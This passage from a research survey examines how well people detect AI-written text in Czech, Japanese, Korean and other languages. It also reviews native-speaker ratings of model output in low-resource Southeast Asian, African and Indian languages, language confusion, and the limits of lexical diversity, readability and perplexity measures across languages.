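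Quite a few signs of AI writing remained in the other languages. Wang and colleagues wrote new prompts to remove the signs in each dataset and repeated the test on 13 of them, where readers' accuracy averaged 72.5%. Accuracy fell from 93% to 52% on Arabic news, where the human articles had no paragraph breaks, but only from 99.7% to 94.3% on Chinese online answers. Some corrections produced new clues. When the prompts for Russian text asked for names and sources, the models kept citing Smith and Jones in academic summaries and the agency RIA Novosti in news. Kazakh cultural detail was the hardest to add. Asked about Stephen King's novel *It*, GPT-4o credited the book to a prominent Kazakh author and invented a plot.

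### Czech readers with and without feedback

The expert annotators had seen a lot of machine text before they started. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary readers can learn to detect it too. They recruited 254 native Czech speakers in early 2025, mostly university students and graduates, with an average age of 24.

Using the method of their Czech benchmark, the researchers had GPT-4o continue the opening of each Koditex text. They then took an excerpt of about 100 words from the model's continuation and another from the author's own. This gave 672 pairs of excerpts, with the two in each pair on the same topic and in a similar style. Each participant saw 17 random pairs, plus three that served as attention checks. For each pair, they chose which text was easier to read and which one a person had written, and rated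 their confidence from 1 to 7. One randomly chosen group learned the right answer after every pair, while the other saw its results only at the end.

Readers without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and those with feedback 65.1%. These are two groups of people, not one group before and after training, and the 65.1% includes the early pairs, when the second group had learned little. The improvement within that group was larger. Its odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve. As a rough illustration for a reader who starts at 55%:

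- **Odds at the first pair**: 0.55 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 1.22
- **Odds after 16 more pairs**: 1.22 × 1.054¹⁶ ≈ 2.8
- **Share correct**: 2.8 ÷ (2.8 + 1) ≈ 74%

Several of the readers' beliefs turned out to be wrong:

- They expected the more readable text to be the human one, although they found GPT-4o's text more readable in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this belief but did not remove it.
- Without feedback, they expected machine text to be heavy with nouns and to sound prepared, like an official document. This helped only when GPT-4o happened to write that way. In the benchmark, the models' longer Czech texts hardly differed from human ones on either of these dimensions.
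- They also associated machine text with many themes, whereas the models in the benchmark usually had fewer themes than the human authors. Their expectation of a more cohesive text does agree with the benchmark.
- They trusted their certainty too much. At the highest level of confidence, the group without feedback was right less than half the time.

For readers with feedback, only one of the eight style dimensions still made a significant difference. They did better when GPT-4o's text was more general than the original. With eight dimensions tested and a p-value of 0.044, this could be due to chance, but it matches both the benchmark and what Wang and colleagues' annotators said about missing detail.

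People who frequently used AI did no better than the others, so exposure alone doesn't seem to teach the skill. Use was self-reported, though, and heavy users may differ. Kirichenko cites a 2025 test in English in which five people who worked with language models daily made one error on 300 articles.

### Ordinary readers and experts

The gap between 55% in Czech and nearly 88% in the nine-language test has at least three possible causes: the readers' experience, the length of the texts and the obvious formatting, which the Czech researchers had removed. A reader has less evidence in one hundred words than in a news article, though more than in the single sentences that Valentini and colleagues' annotators judged.

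Other studies of readers who aren't AI specialists give results closer to the Czech ones. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, showed 403 Japanese adults eight comments on government policy, one by a person and one from each of seven AI systems. More readers judged the comment from OpenAI's o1 to be human (59.3%) than the comment a person wrote (45.2%). The article's text gives 31.5% for the human comment, and Kirichenko repeats that figure, but the article's table lists it for the comment from Claude 3.5. A classifier that used function words and grammatical patterns to tell human from AI comments was 99.8% accurate on the full set of 450. The survey included only one comment from each system, so o1's may have been unusually convincing.

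*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of tests in which readers try to tell AI text from human text, includes a 2025 test in which 63 university lecturers judged German academic texts. Although the lecturers knew the genre well, they recognised only 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

Knowledge of the language isn't enough to recognize AI text either. Park and Han (2026), in *From Intuition to Expertise*, gave three students of Korean language and literature 30 school essays from KatFish, 24 of them written by models from 2024. Their majority verdict was right on 60%, and all 12 errors were machine essays they took for human. They then learned the answers and drew up a scoring guide based on national writing standards, with attention to optional punctuation, spacing and level of formality. They reached 90% on 30 new essays and 100% on a final 10, all at elementary school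 level. Ten essays are too few to put much weight on the last figure, and without a control group it is unclear how much the guide helped beyond seeing the answers. Still, the improvement is consistent with the Czech experiment.

These tests used models from 2024. The Korean poetry study, which used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, is one of the few in which readers judged text from newer models.

### Preferring a text and finding it natural

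Wang and colleagues also asked ten annotators in Chinese, Russian and Arabic to choose between the human text, the first machine version and a machine version written with the better prompt, or to reject all three. They chose the human text about half the time. When they had found the texts hard to tell apart, as with Russian and Arabic summaries, they chose a machine version at least two-thirds of the time.

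Wang and colleagues conclude that people tend to favour machine text when they can't identify the author. But readers chose among three texts, two of them from a machine, so picking at random would also yield a machine text two-thirds of the time. By the same reasoning, choosing the human text half the time shows a clear preference for it. Three out of four annotators did prefer the machine's answers to emotional questions, partly because the human answers from the Chinese site Zhihu could be mean.

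It is also hard to know whether readers prefer a text because they think a person wrote it, or think a person wrote it because they prefer it. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers identified human and machine translations no better than chance, with 34 correct answers out of 60. But in 28 of 30 comparisons, they thought the translation they preferred was the human one.

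Experts and ordinary readers can want different things from the same text, so one group's judgments can't be used in place of the other's. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) tested literary writing in English. Its 28 readers trained in creative writing strongly preferred human excerpts to those of prompted models, while its 516 general readers rated the AI excerpts higher for quality, though they agreed little with one another. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) reports a similar divide over very short stories in Spanish, where occasional readers cared more about readability, entertainment and emotion than about literary form.

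A text that readers prefer or score highly may still not sound native. In a later version of their paper, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han analysed the scores that the three Korean readers gave in the second round. The machine essays averaged 72 points out of 100 and the pupils' 53, with much of the gap coming from spelling and formal register. For natural Korean phrasing, however, the pupils averaged 3.9 out of 5 and the models 2.7. The difference in naturalness is uncertain, because one reader found every model's Korean more natural than the pupils' and another found the opposite. To measure naturalness, researchers have to ask about it separately, as they do when speakers rate the fluency of text in languages with little data, and they need more than three readers.

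## Native-speaker ratings in low-resource languages

Researchers who work on languages with little digital text can't assume, as Park and Han's three readers could, that every text will be in the right language. They also rarely have good human texts to mix in. They usually show native speakers only machine text and ask how fluent or natural it is. The ratings give an idea of whether anyone could use the text, but not of whether a reader would recognise it as a machine's.

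### Six languages of Southeast Asia

*Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Of the languages tested, Indonesian and Vietnamese have plenty of text online. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers but much less text, and Minangkabau and Acehnese, both from Sumatra, have even less. Hitu, from the Maluku Islands, was probably absent from the models' training data, though only the models' developers could confirm this.

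In each language, two native speakers rated the same 810 texts, 30 for every combination of model, length and kind of request. The texts were sentences of about 5 or 15 words and paragraphs of at least 25 words. The raters worked independently and saw only the texts, in random order. A score of 5 means the text reads as if a proficient native speaker had written it, and a 3 means it is clear but has some grammatical errors or awkward wording. A 1 is for unintelligible texts, error messages and texts in another language.

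The table shows the average ratings for paragraphs. The plain request gave only the language, the topic and the length. One of the other two requests added human-written examples, and the other added both examples and words from a dictionary.

| Language | Plain request | With examples | With examples and dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.76 | 4.99 | 4.81 |
| Vietnamese | 4.72 | 4.52 | 3.54 |
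| Javanese | 4.39 | 4.23 | 3.81 |
| Minangkabau | 3.42 | 3.58 | 3.92 |
| Acehnese | 2.63 | 2.74 | 3.44 |
| Hitu | 1.61 | 2.12 | 2.83 |

With a plain request, the ratings fall in the order one would expect from the amount of text in each language. But the averages for the smaller languages hide very large differences between the models:

| Model | Acehnese, plain request | Acehnese, with dictionary | Hitu, plain request | Hitu, with dictionary |
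|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.02 | 4.48 | 2.32 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.52 | 3.13 | 1.52 | 2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.37 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 2.78 |

The Acehnese average of 2.63 is close to GPT's score but far from Gemini's and Claude's. An Acehnese speaker would get readable paragraphs from Gemini and almost nothing usable from Claude. How well a model writes a small language seems to depend heavily on the training text the company chose, and speakers can only find out which models write their language well by trying several.

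Claude's average of 1.00 in Hitu means that both raters gave every paragraph the lowest score. In the published example, Claude did not attempt the paragraph and explained in English that it had no reliable knowledge of Hitu. On this scale, a refusal scores the same as a paragraph of nonsense, though the refusal is much better for a user who can't read Hitu. GPT scored higher, at 1.52, but its text could do more harm if someone printed it on a health leaflet.

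### Supplying words and examples

For many small languages, linguists have compiled a dictionary even where hardly any running text exists online. Sinanta and colleagues use this in a method that needs no further training:

1. They collect a dictionary with each word's part of speech and English meaning, and an example sentence where there is one.
2. One native speaker writes 40 sentences and 5 paragraphs, using words from the dictionary where possible.
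3. For each new text, a program draws 300 words from the dictionary. Thirty come from the 500 or so most common words, and the other 270 are rarer words related to one topic, such as food or travel.
4. The prompt contains these words and three of the speaker's texts, each with its own word list. The model should use the words that fit and ignore the rest.

The method raised the average paragraph rating by 0.5 points in Minangkabau, 0.8 in Acehnese and 1.2 in Hitu. In Acehnese, nearly all of the gain came from the dictionary words, since the examples alone added only 0.1 points. The weakest model gained the most, with Claude's Acehnese paragraphs improving by 1.35 points and Gemini's by 0.47.

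The dictionary could lower a model's score if the model already wrote the language well. For 15-word sentences in Minangkabau, the score of Gemini, the best model, fell from 4.87 with a plain request to 4.55 with the dictionary, while Claude's rose from 2.08 to 3.37. The average score for these sentences still rose.

The drop was largest in Vietnamese, where paragraphs lost 1.2 points and all three models did worse. The Vietnamese annotators found that some of the dictionary's words were correct but unusual in everyday speech, and that more familiar alternatives were missing. The program's method of estimating word frequency may have added to this problem. It has no reliable counts for most of these languages, so it gives each word the frequency of its English equivalent. A bookish Vietnamese word for "eat" would then count as common because *eat* is common in English.

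Dialect was part of the problem in Javanese. The dictionary mostly records the Javanese of Yogyakarta, but one annotator speaks the Arekan dialect and found some of the vocabulary unfamiliar. A reader from Yogyakarta might have rated the same paragraphs higher.

### What the off-target rate measures

Sinanta and colleagues also estimated how far a model's text departs from the requested language by computing an off-target rate, the share of words that are not in that language's dictionary. This costs much less than hiring raters.

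| Language | Dictionary entries | Off-target, plain request | Off-target, with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 71,017 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Vietnamese | 33,968 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Javanese | 65,568 | 25.2% | 9.0% |
| Minangkabau | 33,149 | 37.0% | 6.4% |
| Acehnese | 10,638 | 41.3% | 6.4% |
| Hitu | 1,347 | 83.6% | 6.0% |

The measure counts every word missing from the dictionary as an error, including names, recent loanwords and inflected forms of words listed only in their basic form. Suppose a ten-word Javanese sentence contains a person's name, the word *internet* and a verb with a prefix. If the dictionary lacks all three, the off-target rate is 30%, even though the sentence is correct. This matters more in Javanese, which builds many words with prefixes and suffixes, than in Vietnamese, where words don't change form and a dictionary contains nearly all of them.

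The ratings suggest that the effect is large. In Javanese texts generated from a plain request, a quarter of the words were counted as off-target, yet speakers rated the paragraphs 4.39 out of 5. They would hardly have found the text nearly natural if all those words had really been foreign.

Errors in the other direction are also likely, because five of the six languages are spoken in Indonesia and share many words with Indonesian. When a model slips into Indonesian in a Minangkabau text, the words common to both languages still count as Minangkabau. Claude's Hitu texts seem to have been mostly English refusals, yet they were only 88% off-target, presumably because some words happened to match entries in the dictionary.

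The biggest problem is that the method gives the model words from the same dictionary used to score its output. A model that copied the supplied words in random order would score 0%. In Hitu, a 300-word list contains more than a fifth of the dictionary, so a fall from 84% to 6% was almost guaranteed if the model followed the instructions at all. The study's measure of lexical diversity has the same problem because it counts only sequences of words that are in the dictionary.

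With the dictionary supplied, Hitu, Acehnese and Minangkabau all have off-target rates of about 6%, but native speakers rate their paragraphs 2.83, 3.44 and 3.92 respectively. The off-target rate can show that a model fails to produce the language at all, as it does for Hitu with the plain request. It doesn't measure how good the text is once the words are right, so the ratings are better evidence that the method works.

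### Slipping into another language

Language confusion also affects languages with a lot of text. A model can answer an Arabic question entirely in English, write some lines in each language, or drop a single English word into an Arabic sentence. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) built the first standard test for this problem, with 7,100 prompts in 15 languages. A language-identification program checks each line of an answer, and the answer passes only if every line is in the right language.

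When users wrote in their own language, GPT-4o passed 98.9% of the time and Llama 3 70B 46.0%. Llama 3 passed none of the Korean prompts and 10% of the Vietnamese ones, mostly because it often answered in English. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, passed 99.0%. Such a large improvement within a few months suggests that the older model's problem came from its training and was fairly easy to fix. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) links the problem in the smaller Llama 3 8B to its English-centred tuning.

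Models did worse when English instructions asked for an answer in another language. Llama 3.1 passed 81.4% of these prompts and GPT-4o passed 92.4%. Many developers write their prompts this way, so their users may see more language confusion than people who type a question into a chatbot.

The test has limits that matter for smaller languages. It covers only the first 100 tokens of each answer, so it misses any switch to another language after that. For languages written in the Latin alphabet, its word-level check looks only for characters from other scripts, so it doesn't detect an English word in an Indonesian sentence. Even the best models scored lower in Indonesian than in most other languages, at 92 to 97%. The language identification program may have mistaken some Indonesian lines for Malay, which is very similar.

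By 2025, the leading models rarely made these mistakes in high-resource languages. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models translate into languages with their own scripts, such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, and counted the answers containing at least one character from the wrong script.

| Model | Answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Answers with stray Latin letters |
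|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

They also found that at the points where a smaller Qwen model went wrong, a token in the right language was among its three most likely choices 99% of the time. But the wrong token ranked first in 57% of cases, so always picking the likeliest token wouldn't solve the problem.

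Models confuse languages partly because of how they score the next token. Each token has a vector (a list of numbers), and its score depends on the vector's length and on how well its direction fits the context. In Qwen3 8B, about 11% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from scripts with less text. A Chinese token can therefore score higher than a Hebrew one that fits the context better. Vector length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, whose tokens both have long vectors, or between two small languages.

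Zhang and colleagues address this with a small extra network that predicts which groups of scripts are acceptable next and blocks the others. In one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut the share of answers with stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) describes another approach, which shifts the model's internal states towards the requested language. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) describes a third, which also needs no retraining.

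Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, retrain the model only at the point where it first slips into the wrong language, making the tokens that lead there less likely. They found that recent open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters still have this problem. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, put Ukrainian words into a Korean answer. They ran their experiments twice, once ignoring English words and once counting each as an error, because Korean and Arabic writers often use English abbreviations and technical terms. Training a model to avoid these could make its answers less accurate.

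Script-based counts cannot detect when a model writes Indonesian for a user who asked for Minangkabau, since both use the Latin alphabet. For most small languages, this kind of error is probably more common than writing in the wrong script, and native speakers are best placed to notice it.

### Ten African languages

In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) asked several models for simple sentences of 5 to 15 words to use in training speech-recognition programs. Linguists who speak the languages natively rated the sentences from 1 to 7 for naturalness and readability, and noted whether every word was real.

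| Language | Native speakers (millions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude's sentences with only real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 54 | 6.14 | 5.59 | 96% |
| Bambara | 10 | 6.08 | 3.72 | 82% |
| Northern Somali | 22 | 6.06 | 6.03 | 94% |
| Dholuo | 5 | 5.91 | 3.45 | 94% |
| Chichewa | 9.7 | 5.88 | 5.73 | 87% |
| Wolof | 5.5 | 5.77 | 5.04 | 66% |
| Twi | 9 | 5.53 | 4.67 | 71% |
| Hausa | 50 | 5.14 | 5.67 | 47% |
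| Kinande | 10 | 3.61 | 1.77 | 31% |
| Kanuri | 9.6 | 2.67 | 1.55 | 14% |

DeRenzi and colleagues report that at least one model scored above 5 in eight of the ten languages. That was good enough for their purpose, but text rated 5 does not read naturally. Their guidelines give the English sentence "Many foods from community can help us health-wise" as an example of a 5.

The number of speakers is a poor predictor of a language's rating. Kanuri, Kinande and Chichewa each have about 10 million speakers, but Chichewa scored more than 2 points higher than the other two, which are both in the lowest class of Joshi and colleagues' resource scale. Ratings also varied by model, as they did for Acehnese. Raters found Claude's Dholuo nearly natural but GPT-4o's poor.

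Invented words are a typical failure in the weakest languages. Claude's Kanuri contained words that the lead reviewer recognised as neither Kanuri nor Hausa, the dominant language of the region. Outsiders have trouble noticing invented words because they often follow the sound pattern of the language. The Hausa figure of 47% is surprising for a language with 50 million speakers, but it comes from a single linguist, who may have been strict about spelling.

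Ratings of single sentences also don't show how often a model repeats itself. When DeRenzi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 700,000 Chichewa sentences, only 37% were distinct. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 86% of 530,400 were distinct. Sinanta and colleagues saw the same tendency to repeat, on a small scale, in Minangkabau.

Models also do worse when nobody tells them which language to use. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes a test in which a program checked whether a model answered in the language of the prompt. The model did so for Swahili, but for Bambara, Oromo, Tigrinya, Fon, Sotho and Siswati it often failed or switched to English.

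This seems to conflict with Claude's 6.08 for Bambara, but a model that can write Bambara when explicitly asked may not always do so when a Bambara speaker starts talking to it. The models may also have differed, and language identification programs make more mistakes in small languages. There is a similar contrast for Oromo. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers rated tutoring answers in ten African languages and gave relatively high scores to those in Oromo, Amharic and Somali.

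### How much two raters can tell

Most of the African-language ratings come from two or three linguists per language. In Chichewa, Kanuri, Northern Somali and Wolof, DeRenzi and colleagues found that the ratings depended more on which linguist gave them than on which model wrote the sentence. They then had ten native speakers rate the same 400 Kanuri sentences, 100 from each of four models.

Seven of the ten raters ranked GPT-4o last for Kanuri, with average scores of 1.4 or lower out of 7. The other three ranked it first, and two of them gave it 6.6 or more. The lead reviewer explained that GPT-4o had written good Hausa instead of Kanuri. Many Kanuri speakers know Hausa, so the three probably judged how well the sentences read and overlooked the language, although the instructions required a low score for text in the wrong language.

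A small team of raters could easily have gone wrong here. If two raters are drawn at random from these ten:

- **Neither is one of the three**: 7/10 × 6/9 ≈ 47%
- **At least one is**: 100% − 47% = 53%

So in about half of such pairs, the average would have been far too high. DeRenzi and colleagues estimate that with two raters, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's average is 5.86 points wide on a scale that spans 6 points. For Claude, whose text was at least mostly in Kanuri, they needed five or six raters and 35 to 50 sentences to reach moderate reliability.

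The prompt may also have contributed to GPT-4o's mistake. The published prompt contains two example sentences, both in Hausa. If the researchers used them for every language, they may have nudged the model towards Hausa. This would be easy to test by replacing the examples with Kanuri ones.

Sinanta and colleagues also had two raters per language. The correlation between them was 0.77 in Acehnese and 0.75 in Minangkabau, but only 0.47 in Hitu and 0.37 in Javanese. The higher figures come partly from the large gaps between the models, since two raters will agree that an English refusal is worse than a readable paragraph even if they agree on little else. In Indonesian, nearly all the texts scored close to 5, which left few differences for the raters to agree on, and the correlation between their rankings was just 0.24.

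These correlations don't show whether one rater was stricter than the other, and strictness surely varies between languages too. Differences between raters could alone explain the gap between 4.72 in Vietnamese and 4.39 in Javanese, but the drops to 2.63 in Acehnese and 1.61 in Hitu are too large to explain that way.

Including human-written texts would help a great deal, because a rater's average for them would show what a good text scores in that language. Neither study did this. Researchers could also include a few sentences in the neighbouring larger language to see whether raters notice.

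The rated texts are also very short. DeRenzi and colleagues' raters saw only single sentences, and Sinanta and colleagues' raters saw nothing longer than a paragraph of a few sentences. With a plain request, ratings for Acehnese fell from 3.07 for 5-word sentences to 2.63 for paragraphs, though ratings for Javanese rose from 3.96 to 4.39. A two-page letter in Acehnese may well be worse than the ratings suggest.

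### Mixed languages and dialects

Many people mix languages on purpose, and a model that writes for them has to mix languages the way they do. For *IndicTalk*, Gawande and Singh (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write 1.3 million conversations, each mixing English with one of nine Indian languages. They made two versions for each language, one in its own script and one in the Latin letters that many Indians use in text messages. Two or three graduate students rated the overall quality of ten conversations of each kind from 1 to 5.

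| Language | Native script | Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 4.4 | 3.75 |
| Kannada | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Bengali | 4.25 | 3.4 |
| Hindi | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Malayalam | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Gujarati | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Telugu | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Tamil | 3.61 | 3.5 |
| Odia | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Native script scored higher than Latin script in eight of nine languages, all but Hindi, by half a point on average. With ten conversations per cell, the order of the languages means very little, but a higher score for native script in eight of them is unlikely to be chance. These languages have no standard Latin spelling, so a model may produce spellings that look odd to a particular reader. Hindi may be the exception because it is very often written in Latin letters online.

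Gawande and Singh partly imposed the amount of mixing. In the native-script version, they kept only conversations in which every turn had words in both scripts and reached a minimum degree of mixing, though people who mix languages often say a whole sentence in one of them. In a published Bengali example, the speaker attributes a car's sudden stop to *AEB system-er thanks*, literally "the AEB system's thanks". The phrase looks like a word-for-word translation of "thanks to the AEB system", and few Bengali speakers would say it, however they mixed the two languages.

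Nigerian Pidgin is close enough to English that a model can slide from one into the other. In *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts*, Everistus et al. (2026) compared three versions of one model, which they had compressed to different degrees to run on cheap hardware. The most compressed version was mostly intelligible, but it often repeated itself and mixed standard English into its Pidgin. The least compressed version was the most fluent, and GPT-4o was better still. People in regions with poor connections are the most likely to depend on compressed models, so ratings of large commercial models may overstate the quality of the text these people get.

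Models can also exaggerate a dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), annotators rated how strongly they agreed that a text had features of African American English, with negative numbers for disagreement. The original tweets averaged −0.57, and GPT's continuations of them averaged 0.99. GPT seems to have written a more marked dialect than the people whose tweets it continued, much as Gemini and Command-R may have done in Arabic. The exaggeration could be detected only because this study, unlike those of Acehnese and Kanuri, included the human originals.

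### Languages and models without ratings

None of these rating studies includes an Indigenous language of the Americas, and their results are a poor guide to the quality of AI-generated text in Quechua or Guaraní. Sinanta and colleagues point out that five of their six languages share vocabulary with Indonesian, which probably helps the models, and that their method is untested on languages that form very long words. Quechua has no large related language that could help in the same way, and a dictionary of basic forms would not show the model which endings to use.

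Small European languages fare little better. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) tested free writing with 100 questions in 20 language versions, including Icelandic. Native speakers edited the questions so they would not sound translated. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. People rated a selection of the answers for naturalness from 1 to 7, but only in some of the languages. The questions, answers and ratings are public, so speakers of the remaining languages could add their own ratings.

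Ratings of free writing by the largest models of 2026 are hard to find for any low-resource language. The newest models in these studies, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, are among their companies' cheaper models. Larger models may be better at Acehnese or Hitu, as Sinanta and colleagues acknowledge. WMT (2026), the machine-translation conference that organises the multilingual task, scheduled a new round with a deadline of 1 August for the models' answers and a meeting on 28 and 29 October. Its findings are the first place to look for newer ratings, though rating Hitu or Kanuri would first require finding raters.

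## Automatic scores and model judges across languages

Native speakers who can rate Hitu or Kanuri text are hard to find, so researchers often use automatic scores instead, most of which were developed on English. These scores can be misleading for comparing languages, and some are misleading even within a single language.

### Lexical diversity and word endings

Turkish, like Bashkir and Korean, builds words by adding endings, and this alone can change a vocabulary score. The table compares a short English passage with its Turkish equivalent.

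| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Text | I was in the house. I left the house. I looked at the house. It was my house. | Evdeydim. Evden çıktım. Eve baktım. Benim evimdi. |
| Words | 18 | 7 |
| Different words | 10 | 7 |
| Type-token ratio | 10 ÷ 18 = 0.56 | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 |
| Different dictionary forms | 10 | 4 |
| Ratio with dictionary forms | 10 ÷ 18 = 0.56 | 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57 |

The Turkish passage mentions the house (*ev*) four times, each time with different endings, so a program that splits text at spaces counts four different words. The passage gets the highest possible type-token ratio, although it has the same content as the English and is just as repetitive. Its shortness explains only part of the high ratio, since the first seven English words have a ratio of only 0.86.

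The effect is just as clear in long texts. In *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020), the New Testament in St. Lawrence Island Yupik, an Alaskan language with very long words, has a type-token ratio about nine times that of the English version. The gap mostly reflects how Yupik builds words. Linguists even use the ratio to measure grammar instead of vocabulary, and *What do complexity measures measure?* (2022) treats a high value as a sign of rich word structure. Entropy, the other common measure, has the same problem. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, found that in very large English, Spanish and Turkish collections, one of the two measures largely determines the other.

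The moving window, which Milička and colleagues used for Czech, and MTLD are two common corrections to the type-token ratio that adjust only for text length. To calculate MTLD, a program goes through the text word by word, recalculating the ratio. When the ratio drops to 0.72, the program marks the end of a stretch and starts again. The score is the average length of the stretches. Kirichenko cites a 2010 test in which MTLD was the only measure tested that did not depend on text length. But new word forms keep appearing in a Turkish text, so the ratio falls more slowly, the stretches are longer and the score is higher than for an equally repetitive English text.

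The third fix is to count dictionary forms, which makes the two ratios in the table almost equal. This requires a program that can trace *evden* and *evimdi* back to *ev*, and small languages rarely have one. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) uses FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in more than 200 languages. The measures that depend on grammatical annotation were available for only 33 of these languages, while the type-token ratio and the moving window need only the text.

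Counting dictionary forms also misses some of the differences between machine and human text. Kim and Lee found that models use fewer of the rarer Korean particles and verb endings than people do, which such a count would not show at all. If a model's texts have a low ratio of word forms but a normal ratio of dictionary forms, the model is probably varying its endings less while using a normal range of vocabulary. Researchers who have the tools should therefore report both ratios.

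In low-resource languages, a high lexical diversity score can be a sign of nonsense, because words that a model invents or borrows from a neighbouring language count as new words. Even the off-target rate, despite its faults, would be a useful check before anyone interprets diversity scores for machine-written Kanuri.

Comparing human and machine texts within one language avoids most of these problems, and a unit like the Czech benchmark's normalised style score can then make the results comparable across languages.

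### Sentence length, readability and parsing

The sentences in the English passage average 4.5 words and the Turkish ones 1.75, so average sentence length says little about which language has the more complex sentences. Readability formulas, which combine sentence length with word length, magnify the problem. The best-known one for English, Flesch reading ease, gives higher scores to easier texts:

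- **Score** = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word
- **English passage**: 206.835 − 1.015 × 4.5 − 84.6 × 1 ≈ 118
- **Turkish passage**: 206.835 − 1.015 × 1.75 − 84.6 × 2.286 ≈ 12

A score below 30 normally means difficult academic prose, so the formula rates four sentences that a small child could say as harder than most journal articles. Turkish and several other languages have formulas with different constants. These can rank texts within their own language, but a 60 on one formula doesn't mean the same as a 60 on another.

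Counts of clauses or passives depend on a parser, such as the UDPipe program that Milička and colleagues used. A parser may be less accurate in some languages than in others, and less accurate on machine text than on human text. Suppose a human collection and a machine collection each contain 100 relative clauses, and the parser finds 95 in the first but only 85 in the second, where odd word endings cause errors. The machine texts will then seem to have about 11% fewer relative clauses. A linguist can test for this by correcting the parser's output for a small sample of both collections.

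### Perplexity and tokenisers

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and lower is better. Al Ali and colleagues used the average surprise per token to study detectors, and perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of that average. An average surprise of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

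The trouble is that the average is taken over tokens, and each model family has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same Bashkir phrase the same probability of 0.001:

- **Model A** splits it into three tokens with a probability of 0.1 each (0.1³ = 0.001). Its perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.
- **Model B** splits it into six tokens with a probability of about 0.316 each (0.316⁶ ≈ 0.001). Its perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.316 ≈ 3.2.

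Model B looks three times better, although the two models predict the phrase equally well. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), Schuster and Nakajima had already pointed out in 2012 that perplexities based on different word lists can't be compared.

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) measured how many tokens different tokenisers use per word. The average for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, ranged from 2.92 with T-lite-2.1 to 7.80 with the GPT-2 family, compared with 1.26 to 1.37 for English and 3.00 to 3.75 for Turkish. Because Turkish is also agglutinative, they attribute the difference to the scarcity of Bashkir text rather than to the language's grammar. The script may also matter, because Bashkir uses Cyrillic letters and Turkish uses Latin ones.

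Three native speakers rated samples from six models that had been trained further on Bashkir web text. Bits per byte, in the fourth column, is the total surprise divided by the text's size in bytes. Lower values are better, as with perplexity.

| Model | Tokens per Bashkir word | Perplexity | Bits per byte | Speakers' average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 7.80 | 2.33 | 0.784 | 1.36 |
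| GPT-2 base | 7.80 | 2.49 | 0.844 | 1.68 |
| DistilGPT2 | 7.80 | 2.69 | 0.917 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.81 | 2.90 | 0.549 | 2.52 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 3.80 | 3.29 | 0.462 | 3.28 |
| Phi-3-mini | not measured | 4.12 | 0.704 | 2.22 |

For the first five models, perplexity gives exactly the reverse of the speakers' ranking. Bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a model splits the text, has the same top three as the speakers' ranking, in the same order. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) describes a similar reversal in South Indian languages. A model trained on four of them together had lower perplexity than the single-language models in Telugu and Tamil, but the single-language models had fewer bits per byte in all four.

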